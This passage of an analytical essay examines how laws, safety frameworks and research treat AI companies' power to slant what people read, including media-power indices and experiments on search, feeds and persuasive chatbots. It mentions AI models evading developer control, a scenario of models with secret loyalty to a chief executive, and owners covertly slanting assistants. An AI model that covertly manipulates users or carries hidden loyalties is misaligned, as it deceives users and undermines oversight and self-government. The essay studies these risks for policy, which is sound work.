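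Supporters of the label could answer this objection by estimating the probability of the risk. It is easy to rank an existential risk with a 10% chance of happening this century above one with a 0.01% chance. Without a number, almost any political harm could qualify, much as Ord warned about risk factors. Seger and others have not yet given a probability for concentrated control, and until someone does, the label will convey alarm without helping anyone set priorities.

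### Remedies that depend on public debate

The main argument against treating the harm as ordinary is that ordinary remedies depend on public debate, which the harm impairs. Before a government can break up a gatekeeper, someone has to notice what the company is doing and enough voters have to care. Legislators must then pass a law or keep an existing one, and regulators and judges must be free to enforce it. A company that controls what people read could interfere with several of these steps.

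People who favour market remedies supply some of the evidence for this. According to Green, Kurz thinks politicians who rely on technology companies' money are unlikely to rein those companies in. Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone will work, partly because AI companies have so much political capital. Amnesty describes how Meta threatened to leave Nigeria after the country's competition authority ruled against it. An official there called the threat an attempt to turn the public against the regulator. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* says that populist attacks on courts and regulators often give platforms more freedom as a side effect.

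Most of these examples, though, involve money or the threat to withdraw a service, not control of what people read. Public institutions also continue to act against gatekeepers. In 2024 a US court found that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. A later ruling let the company keep Chrome and Android but required it to share search data with competitors, as Amnesty International USA noted. The damage to public debate is evidently not yet great enough to prevent such cases.

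Whether the damage becomes permanent depends more on whether it grows than on how bad it is today. Suppose serious reform has a 5% chance of succeeding in any given year. If that chance stays the same, reform is 79% likely within thirty years and more than 99% likely within a century. Suppose instead that every year of concentrated control makes the public a little less able to demand reform, so that the chance falls by a tenth each year, from 5% to 4.5%, then 4.05%, and so on. The chance that reform ever succeeds is then only about 40%.

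The two cases look identical in the first year, but the harm in the second case is more likely than not to be permanent. However, the rate of decline is invented, and the decline would have to continue without interruption. A crisis like the one Kurz expects could raise the chance of reform again, as the Great Depression did, and so could a new source of news that the gatekeepers did not control.

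## How laws, AI companies and official reports classify the harm

Legislators, regulators and AI companies keep lists of the worst things AI might do, and these lists influence what companies test for and report. Several include manipulation, but mostly as something a model's user does to other people. They provide much less protection against a company that slants its own assistant. The strictest legal definition also leaves out harm that builds up over years.

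### Fifty deaths in a single incident

California's SB 53 (2025) requires companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". An earlier draft, which a State Assembly committee analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people.

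The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

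A catastrophe under SB 53 can be far smaller than anything philosophers would call one, and 51 serious injuries could be enough. But the law covers only certain kinds of events, so the collapse of fair elections across a continent would not count by itself.

Suppose a dominant assistant gives slightly discouraging answers about a vaccine for three years, and 5,000 people die who would otherwise have taken it. The death toll is a hundred times the threshold, but the deaths do not come from a single incident. A lawyer might argue that the incident was the software update that introduced the slant. Even then, discouraging vaccination is not on the list of acts. If the company's chief executive had ordered the slant, the model would also have been acting under human direction. Dropping the single-incident test alone would therefore not bring this case within the law.

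In one of Hadshar's scenarios, a government buys AI models that have a secret loyalty to the seller's chief executive. SB 53 might cover this if the models acted against the government and more than 50 people died, because the models would have evaded their user's control. But the law's definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so it would not cover an administration's lawful use of a model for propaganda.

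In its findings, the legislature named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as its concerns, and said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. The law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), contrasts this focus with more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy. The findings do not discuss slow harms. The law may exclude them because it was written around incidents that companies can report, not because legislators decided they matter less. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of the models and companies covered, but the law does not schedule any review of its definition of catastrophic risk.

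Some campaigners are using older laws instead. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The suit concerns advanced AI in general, not control of information. But the laws it relies on set no minimum number of deaths, so the plaintiffs do not have to meet SB 53's definition.

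### Harmful manipulation in the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". They can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether the target is a large population or a few people who make important decisions.

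This definition does not specify who does the distorting, so it could cover an owner who slants an assistant's answers as well as a propagandist who uses the assistant to write posts. It also mentions influence that people cannot reasonably detect, which fits the owner's case well. But the code describes the danger as coming from "enabling" manipulation, which a company could easily read as a warning about its customers.

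The code gives less weight to concentration of power. An appendix names it, along with threats to democratic processes and to freedom of expression and information, among the examples companies must draw on when they list possible systemic risks. A company may then conclude that its model does not pose such a risk. To qualify as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products built on a model. Speed and irreversibility count in favour of including a risk but are not required, so the code, unlike SB 53, can cover slow harms.

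The capability condition is a bigger obstacle. A company can make a news story hard to find with an ordinary ranking formula, and it can slant an old model as easily as a new one. This power comes from having many users, and the code treats the number of users only as a contributing factor. The chapter also covers only AI models, not search engines or feeds, although the largest search engines and platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act.

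The experts who chaired the drafting say they wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations. They want the Commission to state that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities, because they consider this the core of the Act's definition. Academic usage of "systemic risk" was broader. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 papers and sorted the systemic risks they described into 13 categories, including concentration of power and large-scale influence on information systems. It found that such risks tend to be cumulative rather than sudden, but did not judge how plausible any of them was.

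The code's reporting rules may do more to constrain owners than its list of risks does. Before releasing a model, a company must tell the EU's AI Office what principles the model should follow and which topics it should refuse to discuss. It must also hand over the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user types anything. An owner who wrote a political slant into those instructions would have to disclose it or break the commitment. A slant that came from the training data would be easier to hide. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta declined.

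### Market concentration in the International AI Safety Report

After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments commissioned a regular scientific review of the risks from general-purpose AI. Its first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), and its first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), both had a section on market concentration. The interim report warned that AI could give a few companies control over more decisions than ever before. A single model might influence choices across many organisations, and someone might deliberately exploit this.

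The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drops the section and covers only labour markets and human autonomy under systemic risks. It discusses concentration again in a chapter on managing risk, which explains that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every service built on it. That passage covers faults and security weaknesses, but not an owner who deliberately uses the same reach.

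Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because policymakers most need help where scientific understanding is weakest. They leave wider social effects to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. This division of labour is reasonable, but it is unclear whether they meant to drop concentration as a result. Concentration is not among their examples of topics that only the 2025 edition addressed, which are bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists concentration of power among the subjects of the new edition. The writers also knew the arguments, since they included Hadshar, Davidson, Seger and Kasirzadeh.

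Human autonomy, by contrast, gained its own section in 2026. Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, which requires people to have values that are their own and to be able to act on them. This is close to the worry about belief offloading. However, most of their evidence concerns effects on individual users, such as doctors who became worse at finding tumours unaided after working with AI, or people who grew dependent on companion chatbots. They mention that such effects could accumulate across political and economic systems until they crossed some threshold, but call this "highly speculative" and note that nobody has a way to measure it.

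Bengio and colleagues put manipulation in a separate section, under malicious use. They note there that many companies are starting to place sponsored content in AI conversations or use AI sales agents. But in both sections they give little attention to an owner who wants to influence politics.

### Persuasion in the companies' own frameworks

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model acquires them. OpenAI's framework began in late 2023 with four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act on their own. OpenAI removed persuasion on 15 April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that recent models had already reached the "medium" level in that category.

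OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would deal with persuasion outside the framework, including through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The limits and investigations are mainly aimed at customers.

The same update introduced five conditions for OpenAI to treat a capability as a risk under the framework. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A slow harm could therefore qualify if it were irreversible. But a company would struggle to measure the effects of a slight slant spread over millions of conversations and several years, let alone show in advance that they would be permanent.

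OpenAI (2026) brought manipulation back in a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. The framework's risk tiers cover cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the EU code requires companies to assess. OpenAI still describes the older framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. It apparently assesses manipulation because regulators expect it to, which is some evidence that official lists can change what companies do.

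In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework. It was concerned that people might misuse a very persuasive model to change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high. On 17 April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" to the framework in some areas. Anthropic acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models in its October 2024 policy but made no commitments about them, saying the capability was not yet well enough understood. The three companies had access to much the same research, so their different choices suggest that the evidence left a lot of room for judgement.

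Companies also publish rules for how their models should behave, and these come closer to addressing the risk that a company will misuse its own models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. One reason it gives, which Hadshar also gives, is that AI could replace the people whose refusal might stop a power grab. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using its models to manipulate people on a large scale or to erode participation in civic life. It also tells the assistant not to steer users towards an agenda of its own.

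These rules would offer some protection against a rogue employee or a customer with political ambitions. They are much weaker against the company's leadership, which writes the rules, trains the models and can change both. In Pettit's terms, users would still be subject to the company's power, because it can lift these limits on its own. Publishing the rules at least lets outsiders compare them with how the model behaves.

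### What large companies acknowledge

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that combines 74 earlier classifications, sorts the risks of AI into 24 categories. Two of them are close to the views described earlier. "Power centralization" is the concentration of power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful AI. "Loss of human agency" covers people handing key decisions to AI, and AI decisions that "diminish human control and autonomy". A third category, disinformation and influence, includes automated censorship and propaganda, so it could apply to an owner, a government or an anonymous troll.

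*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, October 2026) reported how many of the world's largest listed companies publicly acknowledge these risks. The study covered 539 documents from 200 companies, including an annual report from each.

| Risk | Largest 100 companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 12% | 3.9% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |
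| Power centralization | 0% | 0.0% |

In a companion survey of 272 experts on AI risk, power centralization was among the five risks with the most severe expected harm between 2025 and 2030. Across all 24 risks, Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how often companies acknowledged it.

The zero can be explained by the purpose of annual reports, which are written mainly for investors who want to know what could hurt the company. A discrimination lawsuit could hurt it, but a dominant position usually helps. The sample also leaves out companies that were not publicly listed, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's constitution does discuss concentrated power. The figures also don't show what companies are doing about these risks. Of the largest 100, 71 reported taking some action on AI risk, but they rarely gave enough detail for Saeri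 and colleagues to tell which risk it addressed.

### Why the definitions are narrow

These lists focus on users partly because companies do most of the assessing. A developer can test whether a stranger could use its model to write propaganda, and it has a commercial interest in stopping that. To test whether it is manipulating people itself, the developer would have to look for its own misconduct and report it. Outside evaluators could do this better, but only if they could examine the version of the assistant that the public uses and the instructions it runs on.

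Narrow definitions also make laws easier to enforce. Inspectors can count deaths and measure damage in dollars, and an incident has a date from which a 15-day deadline can run. Nobody could date the point at which a public became too poorly informed to govern itself. A law against "undermining democracy" would leave officials to decide what that meant, which is the kind of discretion Hobson and Corry fear.

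As a result, some serious harms have no clear place in these classifications. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, argues that existing rules, including the AI Act, remain "largely oriented toward individual-level harms and specific use cases". Those rules only partly address the damage to institutions that millions of individually acceptable outputs can cause together. This criticism applies better to SB 53 than to the EU code, under which companies should at least consider democratic processes and concentrated power.

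The expert survey defined a catastrophic outcome more broadly, as one that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible, such as democratic norms. This definition would include the loss of self-government in much of the world. It works in a survey because experts only have to give their opinion, but a company facing a fine would dispute its wording in court.

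Drafters also left out harms that were hard to measure, outside their legal mandate or another body's responsibility, so a harm's absence from these lists is weak evidence that it is small. Inclusion is equally weak evidence that a harm is existential, because SB 53 does not require a catastrophe to be permanent, and under the EU code a risk can be systemic even if people could reverse the damage within a few years.

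## How far a dominant news source could swing an election in theory

Laws and safety frameworks list manipulation as a danger but don't estimate how many votes a slanted news source could move. Economists have calculated an upper limit for a single election. It uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions and is not a forecast, but it helps show what makes a source powerful.

The usual measures of market concentration are a poor guide to a news source's power over elections. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) adds up the squares of firms' market shares and gives a monopoly a score of 10,000. American regulators considered a market unconcentrated if it scored below 1,500. In a draft of *Media Power*, Prat (2015) quotes scores of 545 for American radio, 253 for television stations and 191 for daily newspapers. Yet the media critic Ben Bagdikian wrote in 2004 that five companies dominated the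 American media.

Andrea Prat, an economist at Columbia University, thinks markets are the wrong thing to measure. Many people get news from television, a newspaper and a website on the same day, so counting the owners on each platform reveals little about what any one voter hears. *Media Power*, published in 2018, defines a media organisation's power as its ability to get voters to make choices they would not make if reporting were unbiased. To measure this power, Prat starts with individual voters and asks where each of them gets political news.

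### Attention share

Prat divides each voter's attention equally among the news sources the voter follows. Someone who follows only one source gives it all of their attention, and someone who follows four gives each a quarter. A source's attention share is the average of these fractions across all voters.

Attention share differs from reach, which is the fraction of people who use a source at all, and from market share, which is the source's part of the audience on one platform. *Where Do People Get Their News?* (Kennedy and Prat, 2018) illustrates the difference with a country of three equal groups. The first group watches only TV1. The second watches TV2 and reads the newspaper NP1. The third reads the newspaper NP2 and two websites, WS1 and WS2.

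| Source | Reach | Market share | Attention share | Power index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| TV2 and NP1 (each) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| NP2, WS1 and WS2 (each) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 1/8 |

All six sources have the same reach and market share, but TV1's attention share is twice that of TV2 and three times that of either website because TV1's viewers have no other source that could contradict it.

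Equal division is a simplification, made because most surveys record which sources people use but not for how long. Prat's 2020 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, gives a version that uses hours instead.

### The largest gap a source could close

The last column of the table comes from a simple model of an election between two candidates, A and B. If all reporting were unbiased, B would get a share s of the vote. The owner of a source with attention share a wants A to win, and slants the coverage accordingly. In the simplest version, each voter remembers one news item and votes by it. The chance that the item came from the owner's source is the attention that the voter pays to that source. The owner reports only items that favour A, so B loses a fraction a of his votes and keeps

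(1 − a)s.

The election is a tie when this equals one half, which means that s = 1 / (2(1 − a)). Without the slant, B would have led by s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1. The largest lead that the owner could wipe out is therefore

2s − 1 = 1/(1 − a) − 1 = a/(1 − a).

This is Prat's power index. It reaches 1 when a is one half, and Prat caps it at 1 because an owner with half of all attention could already get any candidate elected.

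A source with an attention share of 0.20 has an index of 0.20/0.80, or 25 percentage points. Its owner could turn a defeat by 62.5% to 37.5% into a tie only if every voter is naive, meaning that they take the news at face value. If only some voters are naive and the rest are immune, the attention share must first be multiplied by the naive fraction. With a quarter of voters naive, 0.20 becomes 0.05, and the same source could close a gap of 0.05/0.95, or about 5 points.

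Prat also makes the pessimistic assumptions that the owner cares only about winning this election and will sacrifice any amount of money or reputation to do so, that voters never abandon a source that becomes biased, and that rival outlets do not slant their own coverage the other way. Nobody can know in advance how owners and voters would behave, so Prat calculates the worst case. An article from the World Economic Forum calls the result a basis for "prudential regulation", which deals with the damage a firm could do, whatever its motives. This approach suits the domination argument, which is also about power that a firm may never use.

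Prat also considers a worse case than a/(1 − a), in which the number of news items people remember varies between groups of voters in whatever way helps the owner most. For American media this roughly doubles the index. But if all voters remembered a great deal of news, a source that fewer than half of them followed could not change the result, because the majority would learn which candidate was better.

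The model also covers only one election. To stay in power for decades, an owner's allies would have to win repeatedly, and it becomes harder to believe that voters would never notice the bias or try another source. A high score on the index is therefore very little evidence of permanent harm.

### What the index showed for broadcasters

Prat calculated the index from surveys of American news habits between 2000 and 2012, though only the 2010 and 2012 surveys covered all the main platforms. On the simple version of the index, News Corp, which owned Fox News and the Wall Street Journal, scored 22 points in 2012, Comcast 15 and Time Warner 12. A swing of 22 points would have reversed almost any presidential election. The four most powerful organisations were mainly television companies, and Yahoo News, the most powerful purely online source, came sixth.

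These figures assume that every voter is naive. Prat also worked backwards from an estimate of how many votes Fox News had won for the Republicans in 2000, which implied that 91.5% of voters were immune. News Corp would then have had about a 9% chance of being able to swing a presidential election, given how close past elections had been. But Prat notes that another estimate of Fox News's influence would imply a far larger share of naive voters. The upper limit on a news source's influence depends heavily on this share, which nobody knows well.

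In their full paper, Kennedy and Prat applied the index to 36 countries, using an early 2017 online survey of more than 72,000 people. On average, the most powerful organisation in a country had an attention share of about 12% and could have closed a gap of up to 15 points between two candidates. In every country, at least one organisation had a share of 8% or more. If a quarter of voters were naive, an 8% share was enough to move 1% of the vote from one candidate to the other, closing a 2-point gap. Yet almost none of these news markets counted as even moderately concentrated by the standards of competition law.

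Television still dominated, and of the 88 organisations that ranked among the top three in their countries, 72 were mainly broadcasters and only four were mainly online. Facebook was among the top three in 14 countries. In the United States it reached more people than News Corp (52% against 46%) but had a smaller attention share (5.8% against 10.4%), because its users also got news from many other places.

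The survey method made a large difference. The BBC's power index was 34 points in Kennedy and Prat's online data, but 65 in a face-to-face survey in Britain a year earlier. All of these figures are now out of date, since the 2017 survey took place nearly six years before the release of ChatGPT.

Regulators have used attention shares. When 21st Century Fox tried to take full control of Sky, the European Commission found no threat to competition. Britain's competition authority looked at shares of attention and later objected that the Murdoch family would gain too much influence. Sky had about 6% and News Corp about 3%, and together they would have had roughly 10%, behind only the BBC and ITN. A combined share of that size corresponds to a gap of about 11 points if all voters are naive and under 3 points if a quarter are.

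### When the source carries other outlets

Prat's model fits a search engine or feed well. The owner in the model only leaves out items that favour the other candidate, without inventing any. A search engine or feed can do the same by ranking those items too low for anyone to see. Kennedy and Prat accept that an aggregator with no journalists of its own could influence voters by changing its algorithm. They write that if nothing restrained it, it would have the same ability to affect reporting as any other source.

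News aggregators are difficult to count. Kennedy and Prat treat an aggregator as one more source beside the outlets it links to, so they count someone who uses a feed and four newspapers as giving the feed a fifth of her attention, even if the feed chose many of the newspaper articles she read.

If every voter were like her, the feed would have an attention share of 0.20 and could close a gap of 25 points. Now assume that a quarter of the attention people give to the newspapers also reaches them through the feed. The feed's owner has some control over

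0.20 + (0.80 × 0.25) = 0.40

of their attention, and the largest gap rises to 0.40/0.60, or 67 points. With a quarter of voters naive, it rises from about 5 points to 11. A survey that lists the feed as just another source would miss this entirely.

But the larger figure probably overstates a feed's power, because the company does not have an editor's control over every item. Users choose whom to follow, and their friends choose what to share. This is why Prat, in the 2020 essay, urges extreme caution in comparing attention shares across platforms. A company whose AI assistant chooses the sources and also writes the answer is closer to the owner in the model, because users may never see the articles behind the answer.

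A gatekeeper could also make capture cheaper, even when many news outlets compete. In another model that Prat describes, a politician tries to pay outlets to suppress a damaging story. Each outlet wants the readers and prestige that a scoop would bring, so the politician has to compensate each one, and the total cost rises with the number of independent outlets. If most readers find their news through one feed, the politician could pay only the feed's owner to bury the story.

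Later researchers have adapted parts of this approach to online news, but they measure news outlets rather than the platforms that direct readers to them. In *Who Owns the Online Media?*, Matter and Widmer (2026) calculated attention shares similar to Prat's for news sites in North America and Europe, and found that they correlated strongly with shares of web traffic. Their method counts someone who follows a link from social media as a reader of the news site, without accounting for the platform that chose the link. It also misses anyone who sees only the headline in a post.

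*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) studies the news sites that AI systems cite, measuring concentration with HHI rather than Prat's index. If all traffic from ordinary Google searches passed through AI Overviews and followed their citations, the concentration of American news traffic among owners would rise by 33%. Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026 raised it by 9.9%. The paper does not claim that traffic will follow citations, and it cites an estimate that users click only about one citation in twenty. Its calculation also leaves out Google's own influence on readers who stop at the summary, which is the influence that matters most here.

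### A crowd that shares a source

Prat's index is about an owner who misleads on purpose. A dominant source can also do damage through an honest mistake, as in the earlier example of 101 voters who all copy one assistant. Golub and Jackson worked out when a shared source stops a crowd's separate errors from cancelling out in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010).

In Golub and Jackson's model, each person starts with an estimate of some unknown quantity. The estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent. People then repeatedly replace their own estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of those they listen to. Under fairly mild conditions, everyone ends up with the same number, which is a weighted average of the starting estimates. A person's influence is the weight on their starting estimate. People have more influence when those who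 listen to them are influential, and Golub and Jackson point out that Google's PageRank uses a related calculation to rank web pages.

As the population grows, this consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks towards zero. A small group can prevent that if everyone else continues to give it at least some fixed fraction of their attention, even indirectly.

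Take a million people whose independent estimates each have a typical error of 10. If all of them have equal influence, the typical error of the average is

10/√1,000,000 = 0.01.

Now give one common source, no more accurate than anyone else, a weight of 0.3 and divide the remaining 0.7 equally among the million people. Their errors still almost cancel out, but the source's error does not:

0.3 × 10 = 3.

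The consensus is about 300 times less accurate, and adding another million people would make no noticeable difference. A better source would help, but it would have to be about 300 times more accurate than an ordinary person to bring the error back to about 0.01.

The 0.3 is the source's influence on the final consensus, which can be much greater than the share of attention it gets in any one round. For example, if everyone gives 10% of their attention to a source whose estimate never changes, their own starting estimates keep a combined weight of 0.9 after one round, 0.35 after ten and 0.005 after fifty. In the end, everyone adopts the source's estimate. A gatekeeper that people consult every day, but that does not learn from them, could therefore have more influence than its share of attention suggests.

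A source also gains influence by reaching people first. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents*, an article in the American Economic Review, extends the model to cases where most people initially know nothing about an event. A source's influence is then roughly proportional to the share of uninformed people who first hear of the event through it, with well-connected people counting for more. If much of the public first learned of a bank failure from one feed or assistant, that source would have a lot of influence over what people believe about it, even if they later discussed it with friends.

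AI assistants complicate this further because they learn from what people write. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) adds to the model an AI system that forms its output from the population's beliefs and feeds that output back to the population, then compares the long-run consensus with and without the AI system. People could mistake their own earlier opinions for new evidence when an assistant repeats them. Naive learners are prone to this because they don't account for having heard the same information before.

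All these models leave out ways people correct their mistakes. Golub and Jackson's learners never reduce their trust in a source that has misled them, and they get no new evidence after the start. In reality, people see prices rise and hospitals fill up, whatever their assistant tells them. They are much less able to check what an AI company is doing in secret, which is where Hadshar expects epistemic interference to matter.

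## How much influence experiments have measured

Prat's index sets an upper limit on influence by assuming that voters believe whatever a slanted source tells them. Researchers have also measured how much real people are influenced when someone reorders their search results, changes their feed or gives them an assistant designed to promote a particular view. The results range from no detectable effect to a swing of 21 percentage points. The largest political effects come from experiments that paid people to spend several minutes on one topic and questioned them immediately afterwards.

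### Search rankings

In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments in which undecided voters looked up candidates on a search engine that favoured one of them. According to *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017), the slanted rankings could change voting preferences by 20% or more. *Intertemporal Connections Between Query Suggestions and Search Engine Results* (Bonart and Schaer, 2018) mentions critics who thought Epstein and Robertson exaggerated the effect.

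Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the design with 1,137 Americans and three new topics: whether AI is dangerous, whether fracking is dangerous, and whether people are born gay. They admitted only people who said they had no strong opinion on the topic. Participants read a short paragraph for each side, chose a side, and then searched for up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine that listed real web pages. One group saw one side's pages first, another saw the other side's first, and a control group saw a mixture. The number of people choosing the favoured side rose by 25.0% for AI, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for the question about being gay.

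These percentages sound larger than the change they describe. Of the 246 people who saw slanted results in the AI experiment, 124 chose the favoured side before searching and 155 did afterwards, a rise from 50% to 63%. If a tenth of an electorate were equally undecided, the same shift among them would change about 1.3% of all votes and close a gap of 2.5 points. This could decide a close election, but the estimate comes from a single search, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted until a polling day.

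Many participants did not notice the slant. In the AI experiment, 38% noticed it, although the researchers had done nothing to disguise it. In one of the 2015 experiments, which had more than 2,000 participants, only 8.6% noticed it, and that group moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who did not.

Search rankings seem to influence opinion mainly through what people go on to read. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) found that the slant of a results page helped predict changes of opinion only when people clicked through to an article. AI summaries remove the need to click. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that these summaries also change opinions, and suggests that people use them as a shortcut instead of weighing the sources.

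### Feeds

During the 2020 US election, Meta and academics ran experiments that changed what consenting users saw. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes one that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 people. The change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. In another experiment, about 23,000 Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months. Princeton's school of public affairs reports that they saw much less political news but kept the same political attitudes (Princeton SPIA, 2023). *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes an experiment that moved people on Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. They spent far less time on the platforms, but their politics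 did not detectably change.

All three experiments took something away from people who had used Meta's algorithms for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off, on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable political effect, as at Meta. But among the roughly 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on moved views about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. A shift of that size would take someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal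 investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from whom people follow. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who turned it on began to follow conservative activists, and people who turned it off kept following the same accounts. If they are right, the Meta experiments came too late to measure the effect the algorithm had already had. Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed may react differently. Turning the algorithm on or off did not change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

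Researchers can also rerank feeds themselves. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the feeds of 1,256 people on X for ten days. This changed how warmly participants felt towards the other party by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

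*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to test five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Four rankings aimed to reduce polarisation, for example by promoting posts that showed compassion or curiosity, and the fifth added news from reliable outlets to improve knowledge of current events. On average, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees. That gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change was equivalent to reversing roughly two and a half years of growth. The rankings had no effect on news knowledge or support for partisan violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones.

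### Assistants that argue openly

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models, each instructed to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and raised people's agreement with the model's position by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, much more than a written message from the same model did. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point, so the personal data that gatekeepers hold may be less useful for persuasion than many people fear.

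Extra training mattered more. The researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies from a small model that anyone can download. This made the small model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The ability to persuade is therefore not confined to a few firms, but only the largest firms have an audience that already brings them its questions.

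*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with competitive debaters and professional canvassers in persuasive conversations. The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the issues and had three weeks to prepare. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The table gives the average change in agreement on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had chatted about something non-political.

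| Persuader | Shift produced | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed its lead but did not close it. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

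AI also persuaded people to give money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence. The canvassers, whose firm had collected for that charity for years, raised it by less than 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion faded. When the researchers questioned 2,782 people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

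### Eight weeks of covert argument

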